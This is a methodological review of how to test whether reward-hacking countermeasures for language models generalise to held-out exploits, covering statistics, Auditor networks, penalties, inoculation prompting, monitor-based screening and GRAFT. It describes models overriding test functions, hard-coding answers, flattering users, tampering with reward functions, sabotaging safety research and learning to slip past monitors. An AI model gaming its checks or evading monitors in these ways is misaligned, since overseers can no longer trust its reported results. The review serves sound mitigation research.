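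The tuning search should try the same number of settings for every method, including ordinary reinforcement learning and a simple fix such as subtracting a fixed penalty from flagged attempts. It should cover the learning rate and the length of training, because a shorter run gives the model less time to discover an exploit. Three methods with ten settings each and five repetitions per setting require 150 tuning runs before the final ones, even without rotating the validation families. If that takes too much compute, a smaller search for every method is better than a large one for the new method and none for the others.

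Unequal tuning is usually discovered when someone else repeats the comparison. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small models whose developers had reported better mathematics scores after reinforcement learning. Under one standard setup, the improvements on a 30-question competition test were within the range of chance variation in the starting model's scores. Readers can look for earlier warning signs, such as a paper that omits how many settings were tried for each method, or a baseline whose best setting is at the edge of the range searched.

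### Open the test once

Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good versions of a countermeasure on the test families, and their measured reductions differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The version with the largest measured reduction will look about 4.6 points better than it is, and that advantage will disappear on fresh families.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers who select on test data say so and state a policy that limits their access to it. For exploits, the simplest policy is to evaluate each final model once, following a plan whose date others can verify. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes one result as predicted rather than pre-registered because its researchers wrote the prediction before the experiment but did not timestamp it. Seven replications have timestamped plans.

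*EvalSafetyGap* lists what a sound report states, and that list covers much of what should go into the plan. It includes the unit of analysis, whether the model can inspect the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

The plan should also have a rule for dropping faulty families. In the later djinn experiment, EleutherAI discarded two of the 12 families because their problems were poor. It left two more out of its main analysis because badly written code can trigger them by accident. Both exclusions are sensible, but a researcher who makes such choices after seeing which families favour a method can make it appear to work when it doesn't. Reporting the results with and without the excluded families would show how much the exclusions change them.

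A held-out exploit test needs to hold out exploits as well as prompts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) monitors training with eight fixed prompts and uses 32 others for the final test. This split guards against tuning to particular prompts but not against tuning to particular exploits.

### Repeat the whole run

Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never finds, so two runs of the same method can end very differently. Suppose that each run has a 40% chance of finding an exploit and hacking heavily afterwards, and that the countermeasure does nothing. With one run per method, there is a 24% chance that the ordinary run hacks and the countermeasure run doesn't, which would make the countermeasure look fully effective. With three runs per method, the chance that all three ordinary runs hack and none of the countermeasure runs do is about 1.4%.

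Testing one trained model many times makes its score more precise but cannot show how a second training run would have turned out, so it is no substitute for repeating the training. The variation in a single model's answers can also be large. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on tests of 30 or 40 questions. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests that small.

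Each repetition should start with a new search for settings, as in DomainBed, and should divide the training families again for validation. If the budget allows, some repetitions should also use a different split between training and test families, fixed in advance. Five training runs, the number in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, seems a reasonable minimum. The report should list the hack rate for each run, since an average of 24% could come from five runs with similar rates or from two with high rates and three with rates near zero.

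### Report hacking and task success together

A countermeasure can lower the hack rate by making the model worse at everything. In this invented example, each model makes 200 attempts.

| Training | Correct | Hacks | Failures | Hack rate | True success | Hacked share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60 | 60 | 80 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Countermeasure A | 90 | 20 | 90 | 10% | 45% | 18% |
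| Countermeasure B | 20 | 20 | 160 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A and B look equally good on hack rate alone. With A, the model solves more problems honestly, while B has cut hacks and correct solutions by the same proportion. The measure in the last column comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which also reports correctness and the share of attempts that the verifier accepts. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports both the hack rate and the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt.

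Djinn's problems are a poor test of whether a model has lost ability. EleutherAI kept only problems that DeepSeek Chat V3 could not solve, so a weaker model's true success rate may start near zero, too low to show a decline. A set of easier problems without exploits would measure lost ability better.

The hack count also needs checking, because it can be too high or too low. In one of EleutherAI's reinforcement learning runs, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed verifier had too few tests to catch. Hacks can also be missed, since a program that contains an exploit but also solves the problem correctly passes both verifiers. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploits separately. To check the automatic labels, Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found three false alarms and no missed hacks.

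Finding none in 50 runs doesn't rule out missed hacks in a few percent of all runs. The usual standard error of a proportion, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is zero when *p* is zero. For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other intervals, including the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to about 7% for 0 out of 50. Missed hacks in a few percent of runs would matter, because Thaman's highest hack rate for any model was 13.9%. The same interval applies when a countermeasure is tested in 50 attempts and no hacks occur.

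### Calculate the retained gain

The retained gain compares the reduction on a held-out family with the reduction when training includes that family:

$$\text{retained gain}=\frac{h_0-h_m}{h_0-h_{in}}$$

Here $h_0$ is the held-out family's hack rate without the countermeasure and $h_m$ is its rate with the countermeasure, both after training that leaves the family out. $h_{in}$ is the family's rate after training that includes it and uses the countermeasure. After recording the first two rates in djinn, a researcher could get $h_{in}$ for all 13 test types by training once more on all 26 types, with the same settings and the same total number of attempts.

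In the first row of this table, the retained gain is 12/24, or 50%. The other rows are cases where the ratio misleads.

| Invented case | $h_0$ | $h_m$ | $h_{in}$ | Retained gain | Reduction on the held-out family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear result | 30% | 18% | 6% | 50% | 12 points |
| Little hacking to begin with | 4% | 3% | 2% | 50% | 1 point |
| Weak countermeasure | 30% | 27% | 26% | 75% | 3 points |
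| Training teaches the exploit | 30% | 24% | 33% | −200% | 6 points |

In the second case, which resembles Qwen, 200 attempts per rate would give 8, 6 and 4 hacks. One more hack with the countermeasure would lower the retained gain from 50% to 25%, and one fewer would raise it to 75%. In the clear case, one hack would change it by about 2 points.

The weak countermeasure has the best positive ratio because it reduces hacking so little even on exploits included in training. In the last case, including the family gave the model practice at the exploit, which the countermeasure could not fully suppress. This made the denominator negative, so the ratio is not useful, although hacking fell by 6 points on the held-out family.

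Researchers have had the same problems with the performance gap recovered, a ratio of the same form. It comes from experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, and it measures the share of the gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong model that this training closes. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the ratio invalid when the weak model beats the strong one. This happened with one pair of models on a common-sense test, where the weak model scored 89.4% and the strong one 89.1%.

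Small samples also distort the ratio. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports an 8.2-point gap between two models on 500 mathematics problems and a 10.8-point gap on a larger set. A 5-point improvement would be 61% of the first gap but 46% of the second.

Differences in points avoid the unstable denominator. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports how far reward models trained in one domain fall short of a model trained on the test domain. The gaps for four methods range from 5.45 to 8.05 points. About 5.2 points of each gap come from the change of domain and would remain even with correct training labels. The equivalent gap for a countermeasure is $h_m-h_{in}$, which is 12 points in the clear case and 1 point for the weak countermeasure.

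A report should give all three rates for every family and calculate the ratio only where $h_0-h_{in}$ is clearly above zero. Averaging the four ratios in the table gives −6%, although hacking fell in every case. The report should also give the held-out rate for the best simple fix.

### Add families before attempts

A countermeasure may work well on some held-out families and badly on others, so its average reduction depends on which families happen to be in the test. With *F* families and *m* attempts per family for each model, the standard error of the average reduction is

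$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{F}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

The first term, $\sigma_b$, is the standard deviation of the true reduction across families. The second, $\sigma_w$, is the standard deviation from chance in the difference between one attempt with the countermeasure and one without, which is about 60 points for hack rates of 18% and 30%. More attempts shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_b$ is 20 points, the standard error for 13 families cannot fall below $20/\sqrt{13}$, about 5.5 points.

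| Families | Attempts per family, each model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 7.6 points |
| 13 | 50 | 6.0 points |
| 13 | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 13 | Unlimited | 5.5 points |
| 26 | 25 | 4.6 points |

Going from 50 attempts per family to 500 barely lowers the standard error. Spreading the original 650 attempts over twice as many families lowers it to 4.6 points. The formula treats attempts within a family as independent, so they should target different problems where possible.

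Qiu measured this effect with real scores. The standard deviation of the score across random draws was 2.7 points when 100 mathematics problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) describes a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

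With only 13 families, a 95% interval extends about 2.2 standard errors, or 12 points, in each direction. An average reduction of 12 points, as in the clear case above, is therefore only borderline statistically significant. The true average reduction would have to be about 17 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting a true reduction of 10 points would take about 34 families, more than djinn has.

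Pooling all the attempts without this calculation makes the error bar far too small. It also gives more weight to families with more problems. In the later version of djinn, three of the ten test types supply 45% of the problems, and bad code can trigger two of those three by accident. Averaging within each family first corrects both the error bar and the weighting. Even standard errors that allow for grouping tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups.

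Comparing two countermeasures takes fewer families than measuring the effect of either, if both are tested on the same ones. Miller recommends analysing the differences between paired scores, since questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Suppose each countermeasure's average reduction has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the two sets of reductions have a correlation of 0.8 across families. The standard error of the difference between the averages would then be about 3.5 points, compared with 7.8 if each countermeasure were tested on a separate set of 13 families.

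## Countermeasures tested on exploits outside their training

A precise estimate of how well a countermeasure works on new exploits would require dozens of exploit families. The experiments that come closest use only a few. In an early one, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits. According to a later paper, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, such training can lead models to edit their own reward function or alter a task checklist to look more successful. Denison and colleagues also retrained a model not to exploit the milder tasks, which reduced reward tampering but did not eliminate it. This suggests that training against mild exploits can also reduce a severe one. Because tampering was rare even before the retraining, the experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

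*Honesty to Subterfuge* also reports that GPT-4o can start gaming such tasks without any training on them, by reflecting on its earlier attempts, so a hack rate based on single attempts could miss this behavior.

### An Auditor that meets an unfamiliar exploit

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues tried every pairing of three exploits: flattery, padding and code gaming. They measured flattery by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and padding by the average length of an answer in tokens (short pieces of text). Code gaming means writing expected outputs into a program or manipulating its tests.

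Their method trains two networks against a fixed reward model, which scores responses as a stand-in for human preferences. The Hacker is a language model that earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuine. It learns to recognize exploits from Hacker responses that outscore the answer people preferred but lack what usually sets preferred answers apart from rejected ones. Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and use it to adjust the reward *R* in an ordinary training run:

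$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2, a response the Auditor rates at 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated at 0.2 keeps 4%.

The table shows how much each exploit occurred after training with different Auditors.

| Auditor's training exploit | Flattery | Padding (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
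| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

An Auditor trained on flattery lowered code gaming by 13.1 points, compared with 41.7 points for one trained on code gaming, so the retained gain is 31%. Using the Auditor trained on all three exploits as the reference would give 33%. The single-exploit reference is a better match because both Auditors then learned from one exploit each. The choice of reference changes none of the six ratios by much more than two points.

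| Auditor's training exploit | Retained gain on flattery | On padding | On code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | – | 91% | 31% |
| Padding | 89% | – | 23% |
| Code gaming | 52% | 55% | – |

Beigi and colleagues measured how reliably an Auditor rates a genuine response above an exploit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the exploits they were trained on. They scored nearly as well, 0.75 to 0.77, when trained on flattery and tested on padding or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when either the training or the test exploit was code gaming. Flattery and padding probably look similar to the Auditor because both rely on superficial qualities that the reward model wrongly rewards. Code gaming depends on the code's tests, and Beigi and colleagues found that it forms a separate cluster in the reward model's activations.

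An Auditor that does little better than guessing shouldn't be able to prevent half of all flattery, so something else may have contributed to the 52% and 55%. A separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B points to a likely cause. Beigi and colleagues gave one Auditor randomly chosen examples in place of suspected exploits, and it scored only 0.58. Training with it still lowered flattery from 67.6% to 49.2% and code gaming from 56.9% to 39.6%, which is 59% and 45% of the reductions the full method achieved. An unsure Auditor may rate almost every response near the middle, which shrinks all rewards and weakens training in general. The transfer to and from code gaming is no larger than this effect, so it is poor evidence that the Auditor recognized an unfamiliar exploit. The transfer between flattery and padding is much larger and harder to explain this way.

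A comparison with a simple method, a KL penalty, leads to the same conclusion. Beigi and colleagues also tried this penalty in their main experiments. It discourages the model from drifting from its starting point and requires no knowledge of any exploit. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B, whose hack rates before reinforcement learning match those in the cross-exploit test.

| Exploit | KL penalty | Best Auditor trained on another exploit |
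|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 57.6% | 42.1% |
| Padding | 271 tokens | 178 tokens |
| Code gaming | 47.9% | 48.2% |

The method keeps most of its gain and most of its lead over the KL penalty on flattery and padding, but on code gaming it loses most of its gain and all of its lead. The KL penalty lowered helpfulness from 77.4 to 67.8 in the flattery task, while an Auditor trained on the test exploit barely lowered it. The cross-exploit results don't include helpfulness scores, so an Auditor trained on a different exploit might have lowered helpfulness about as much as the KL penalty did.

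These experiments also differ from a test that removes the exploit from training. Without an Auditor, the hack rates are close to those from ordinary training on each exploit's own task, so the model apparently practised the test exploit, which was new only to the Auditor. A developer would be in a similar position if an exploit new to the monitor appeared partway through training.

Beigi and colleagues used three random seeds. They compared hack rates and task performance at different values of γ, then set it to 2 for flattery and padding and to 3 for code gaming. They also chose the Auditor's size separately for each task. If they carried these choices into the cross-exploit tests, the results include some oracle selection.

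### Penalizing one exploit and measuring another

Khalifa and colleagues did remove the test exploit from training. After learning to override the test script in arithmetic puzzles, their Qwen2.5-7B model turned to hard-coding values from the visible tests on ordinary programming problems. To see whether a penalty on the first exploit would reduce the second, they trained the model on the puzzles with this reward:

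$$R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if it passes honestly}\\ 1-p & \text{if it passes by cheating}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

The penalties tested were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Even at 0.75, cheating earned more than failing, so it was still the better option for a model that couldn't solve a puzzle. Cheating at these puzzles always involves changing a protected part of the files, so comparing the files before and after is enough to detect it.

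Larger penalties led to less hard-coding. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The exact retained gain is unknown because Khalifa and colleagues did not train a model with a penalty on hard-coding itself. Such a penalty could at best have lowered the rates to zero, so the retained gain is at least 23/38 (61%) on HumanEval and 11/14 (79%) on LeetCode.

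That result is better than the Auditor's transfer from flattery to code gaming, but the test was easier because the model never earned reward for hard-coding. It apparently picked up the habit from learning to override the script, and the penalty reduced that learning. If the model were next trained on problems that rewarded hard-coding, it might learn the new exploit as readily as any other model. The experiment is good evidence that penalizing one exploit can keep cheating from spreading, but weak evidence that the penalty would protect a model rewarded for a different exploit.

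Even with the penalty, the model's hack rate on HumanEval was 15%, five times the 3% measured before any of this training. The exact figure is uncertain because Khalifa and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to identify hacks. On HumanEval solutions from the model trained without a penalty, its labels differed from those of human reviewers 14% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs.

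They compared the penalty with three other countermeasures, but only on the puzzles. All four brought the hack rate below 20%, with different effects on honest performance:

- A prompt that forbade changing the tests made the model much worse at the puzzles. The stricter of two versions reduced its true success rate to zero, and the milder one left it near 40%.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it may cheat, then leaves out that permission at test time. The model cheated on nearly every training puzzle and almost never at test time, but its true success rate dropped early in training and only partly recovered.
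- With the penalty, the success rate recovered and kept improving throughout training.
- Data filtering removed the few examples of cheating from the worked solutions that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero and the success rate reached about 78%, the highest of any method.

Filtering was the best method on the puzzles and required only one exact check of each example. It worked because this model needed examples of cheating to learn to cheat, so it could not have helped with the two models that learned without any. A model that never learns to override the script would probably also hard-code less, but the only results on hard-coding are for the penalty.

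### New problems with the same exploit

The countermeasure in *From Rebound to Remedy* had an even easier test, because the exploit was the same one used in training. Wu and Tang let models rewrite the function that tests their code, then measured the hack rate on new LeetCode problems where the models could still rewrite it.

Their method looks for signs of cheating in the model's internal activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about matters other than programming, such as closing support tickets. One sentence in each pair describes taking a shortcut and the other describes doing the job properly. The average difference between the activations for the two sentences gives a direction that stands for taking a shortcut. During training, the better-performing version of the method changes the reward *r* of every attempt that scores above average along this direction:

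$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

Here *z* is how far the attempt's score is above average, in standard deviations, and σ(*z*) rises from ½ towards 1 as *z* grows. With α = 1, the formula at least halves the reward of these attempts. With α = 2, it makes the reward zero or negative, so the model learns to avoid what it did. That probably explains why the hack rate of Phi-4-mini, one of the two main models, fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

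Wu and Tang also tested a simpler penalty, based on asking Claude 4.5 Haiku whether an attempt seemed to exploit the evaluator. In another experiment, which amounts to a second simple fix, they trained the models without write access to the tests, then gave them access when measuring the hack rate.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama 3.2 3B: hack rate | Llama 3.2 3B: problems solved |
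|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writable tests, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Writable tests, penalty from Claude | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Writable tests, shortcut direction | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Read-only tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The penalty from Claude reduced hacking about 90% as much as the method did. Making the tests read-only beat both on every measure, and the models rarely cheated even after they regained write access. The method has therefore yet to show an advantage over the best simple fix, even on the exploit it was trained against, though this doesn't undermine the study of how hacking develops.

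The lead over Claude's penalty also depends on tuning. Wu and Tang chose α = 2 after comparing hack rates and problems solved on Phi-4-mini, and they describe no similar search for Claude's penalty. With α = 1, their method would have done far worse than that penalty. The 8.5-point lead on Llama is somewhat more convincing, because they reused the α chosen for Phi-4-mini.

This method would still be a good candidate for a test on new exploits. Its direction comes from sentences unrelated to code, so it might respond to forms of cheating that its designers had not foreseen. However, Wu and Tang picked the shortcut direction over two others, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, because it tracked the rewriting of tests most closely. A fair test would have to choose the direction without using the exploit it tests on.

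### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting means asking for the cheating in the training prompt instead of penalizing it, so that the model learns to cheat when asked rather than in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward.

In a coding experiment on inoculation prompting, every example solution hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. During training, the prompt asked for a program that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. The evaluation used ordinary prompts and new problems, and counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed either of two hidden ones. All four inoculation prompts worked better than a baseline that left training unchanged and added a request for a general solution at test time. Two of the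 four produced models that solved more problems than the original model, even though every training example was a hack. The results are averages over five training runs, but the evaluation measured hard-coding, the same exploit as in training.

In another experiment, they trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. Most of the training prompts that told the model to treat the user as correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. This agreement also fell on other kinds of problem, which were outside the training data but tested the same behaviour, agreeing with the user.

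None of these experiments tests a new exploit, but some of the less successful prompts suggest that the protection is narrow. In a setup much like Colored MNIST, Wichers and colleagues trained a model to rate restaurant reviews using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, then reversed the pattern in the test. A prompt that described the pattern recovered most of the lost accuracy, while prompts that described a similar pattern for food or shoe size did much worse. In the mathematics experiment, asking for praise during training made the model praise the user less afterwards but mostly failed to reduce its agreement with wrong answers. Praise and agreement are both forms of flattery, so a prompt that names one exploit may offer little protection even against a closely related one.

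Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour in advance. To choose a prompt without test data, they propose picking the one that most strongly elicits the behaviour before training. Across four settings, the strength of this elicitation correlated with how well a prompt worked, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.90. This way of choosing failed for Qwen 2, the main model in the coding experiment, because none of the prompts made it cheat before training. Small changes in wording could also matter. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in one prompt made it much less effective.

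Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misbehaviour. Their models learned to hack coding tasks, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. As Jose and Stastny recount, telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable left the hacking in place but prevented most of the broader misbehaviour. This result is useful, but it doesn't show whether an inoculated model would use a new exploit, because sabotage isn't another way to earn reward on a task.

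Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with their Llama model, using 103 coding problems and five training runs for each condition. The inoculated models behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. Satvik Golechha and colleagues had earlier tried other open models and found no measurable benefit, so the effect may depend on the model or the training setup.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on documents that presented hacking as acceptable. The model then approved of hacking when asked about it, but once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. A test of only the model's stated views would have wrongly suggested that the documents worked.

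Standard tests can also make inoculation prompts look more effective than they are. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with these prompts behaved well on ordinary questions but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured misalignment, not hack rates, but they suggest that a test on new exploits should also use prompts that resemble those from training, because a coding agent is likely to receive similar instructions in use.

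The wording of an inoculation prompt may involve a trade-off between effectiveness and coverage of new exploits. Wichers and colleagues found that specific descriptions worked better on the restaurant reviews, and Khalifa and colleagues' prompt named the exact function to override. But a developer can't describe an exploit that nobody has found yet. A general permission to do whatever passes the tests would cover more exploits, but it might work less well on each of them. An experiment could test this by training models with each kind of prompt on some exploits, then measuring the hack rate on others after removing the prompt.

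### Protocol steps in each experiment

The table compares these experiments with the main steps of a held-out exploit test. It omits *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, although that paper tested a new exploit. It uses Jose and Stastny's experiment as the example of inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning.

| Experiment | New exploit in the test? | Simple alternative on the same test? | Settings chosen without the test exploit? | Training runs | Retained gain |
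|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* | Yes, for the Auditor | Yes, but only in the main comparison | Probably not | 3 | 23% to 91% |
| Khalifa and colleagues, penalty | Yes | No | Yes, all three penalties reported | Not reported | At least 61% and 79% |
| *From Rebound to Remedy* | No | Yes | No | Not reported for countermeasures | Not measured |
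| Wichers and colleagues, coding | No | Yes | Not needed, all prompts reported | 5 | Not measured |
| Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompts | No, broader misbehaviour | Yes, tasks without the exploits | Yes, prompts from an earlier study | 5 | Not measured |

Khalifa and colleagues could fill the largest gap in their result with fairly little extra work by training the model on programming problems with a penalty on hard-coding. This would measure the gains the model actually retains, for which they now have only lower limits. Training the already penalized model on the same problems without that penalty would show whether it still avoids hard-coding once hard-coding earns reward.

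The Auditor experiments provide all the rates needed to calculate a retained gain, but their six results come from only three exploits. A developer can't know in advance whether the next exploit will be as similar to the training exploits as padding is to flattery, or as different as code gaming is from both. Testing on the many exploit types in djinn, which EleutherAI used to measure how cheating spreads, would give a better idea of what is typical.

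## When the measured cheating rate falls for other reasons

A retained gain depends on measured hack rates, and a measured rate can fall while the model stays as ready to cheat as before. For example, the check may miss more of the hacks. Suppose a model hacks in 20% of attempts and a monitor catches 90% of those hacks, so the measured rate is 18%. If the model still hacks in 20% of attempts after further training, but in ways that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the measured rate drops to 2%.

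A model may also learn what the grader detects and behave well only when a check seems likely. Closing known loopholes, as Thaman did, also lowers the measured cheating rate, even if the model has not changed.

### Penalties and screening with Qwen3-4B

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to count hacks without relying on the monitor they are testing. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, made this possible by building three training environments, each with one known loophole. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in all three.

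| Environment | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for wrongly agreeing with the patient | Accept whatever diagnosis the patient suggests |
| Biographies | Points for the number of facts, the share that are true, and quality | Invent facts |

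For each environment, they also trained a control model with the loophole removed. The control shows how much the model can improve without hacking, so a model trained with a successful countermeasure should match it on both hacking and performance. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier report from the same project, found that in programming, the model trained with the loophole hacked in about 79% of test attempts, while the control hacked in about 0%.

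The earlier experiments compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged attempts from the training update instead of lowering their reward. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and both models ended up better at programming than the control. Screening was slightly worse at preventing hacking because it does not discourage related habits. The model kept writing its own test functions in solutions that were also correct, and did so increasingly often during training. With less accurate monitors, penalties still prevented more hacking than screening but hurt programming performance more, probably because they also punished honest solutions. These results come from three training runs per condition.

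In the 2026 experiments, Wong and colleagues used ten runs per condition and monitors more like those a developer would have. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other was a judge, a larger language model that reads the response. They trained the probe on other datasets and left the loophole out of the judge's instructions. When they used either monitor to apply a simple penalty in the programming environment, most runs still ended in hacking. The models often learned to cheat in ways that the monitor missed. Three judges not used in training then became less accurate too, so a second judge is a poor substitute for an exact check.

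Rewards in the programming environment help explain why a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its effect. An unnoticed hack earns 3.5, and a flag costs 3. If the monitor catches a share *r* of the hacks, the average reward for hacking is

$$3.5-3r$$

Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt had an expected reward of about 1.25 when hacking began to spread, given a 35% success rate and a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks lowers the expected reward for hacking to 0.8, which is less than for an honest attempt. If the monitor's catch rate falls below 75% during training, hacking has the higher expected reward.

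Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but with the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues rightly count these runs as failures, although they might have looked like successes if judged by hack rate alone.

Hacking is also less common when the training problems are easier. Without any monitor, every run hacked when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, but only 60% of runs did when it could solve 49%. Easier problems give the model more reward for honest work.

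### Improved monitors in two further settings

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from programming to medical chat and biographies. They set the monitors to flag more attempts, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. They used the probe to screen rather than to penalize.

The abstract on the ICML website reports that reward hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in these two settings. The full text from November 2026 is more cautious, and says that some of the interventions brought hacking back to its level before training. It gives these changes relative to training with no monitor:

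| Improved monitor | Medical chat | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | −23.2 points | −86.2 points |
| Probe | −22.4 points | −9 points |

A 23-point fall cannot be a fall from 70% to 0%, so the abstract's figure may be for the share of training runs that hacked, or it may come from earlier results. In medical chat, both monitors still reduced the hack rate to that of the control. The judge did so without lowering performance, while the probe lowered it by 1.2 points.

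The researchers designed the monitors partly with these exploits in mind. The general changes, such as flagging more attempts, came from experiments with a different exploit, so their success with flattery and invented facts is evidence of transfer. But the researchers chose the probe's training data to suit each environment and set the judge's threshold using examples from that environment. Each model also faced the same exploit in training and in the test. The judge's results are better evidence about unfamiliar exploits than the probe's, because the judge's instructions described reward hacking only in general terms.

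The programming results suggest that a probe prevents hacking more reliably when it is trained on examples of the exploit. In the 2025 experiments, a probe trained this way kept hacking at 0% in all three penalty runs. In the 2026 experiments, when the probe's examples came from elsewhere, most penalty runs hacked. A probe trained on attempts from earlier hacking runs suppressed the hacking again. On biographies, the probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

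### How GRAFT uses a monitor

Instead of penalizing flagged hacks, developers can confine what the model learns from them to removable parameters, as Hu, Ward and colleagues proposed. Cloud and colleagues, who include both of them, give this method a fuller test under the name GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It works as follows:

1. The developers freeze a pretrained model and add two equally large sets of new neurons to each of its layers, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
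2. The model attempts the training tasks with both adapters switched on. The monitor flags some attempts as hacks, but every attempt keeps its ordinary reward.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter.
4. Alongside this, the model trains with only the retain adapter switched on, usually in a separate "anchor" environment without hacks, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter.
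5. After training, the developers remove the forget adapter.

The updates to the two adapters follow these gradients:

$$g_R=\frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_R}\big[L_U+0\cdot L_F+L_A\big],\qquad g_F=\frac{1}{N}\nabla_{\theta_F}\big[L_U+2L_F\big]$$

Here $\theta_R$ and $\theta_F$ are the parameters of the retain and forget adapters, and *N* is the number of attempts. The losses $L_U$, $L_F$ and $L_A$ come from unflagged, flagged and anchor attempts. The zero keeps flagged hacks out of the retain adapter, and the factor of 2 makes up for this. Without that factor, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than other behaviour, and the monitor would act as a hidden penalty.

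Hacks that the monitor misses still update both adapters, so it isn't obvious why removing the forget adapter should help. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a model already earning high reward from flagged hacks has little more reward to gain by finding others. The forget adapter may also make all hacking more likely, in which case the retain adapter learns less from an unflagged hack. They say their evidence for this second explanation is limited.

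### GRAFT on hacks that the monitor missed

The main experiment uses the arithmetic puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, whose penalty relied on an exact check. Cloud and colleagues instead used a monitor designed to flag every attempt that swaps in a test that always passes, and to miss all other hacks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the puzzles, then gave it LeetCode problems on which it could hard-code the answers to the visible tests, an exploit that the puzzles don't allow.

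| Training | Hack rate on the puzzles | Hard-coding on LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
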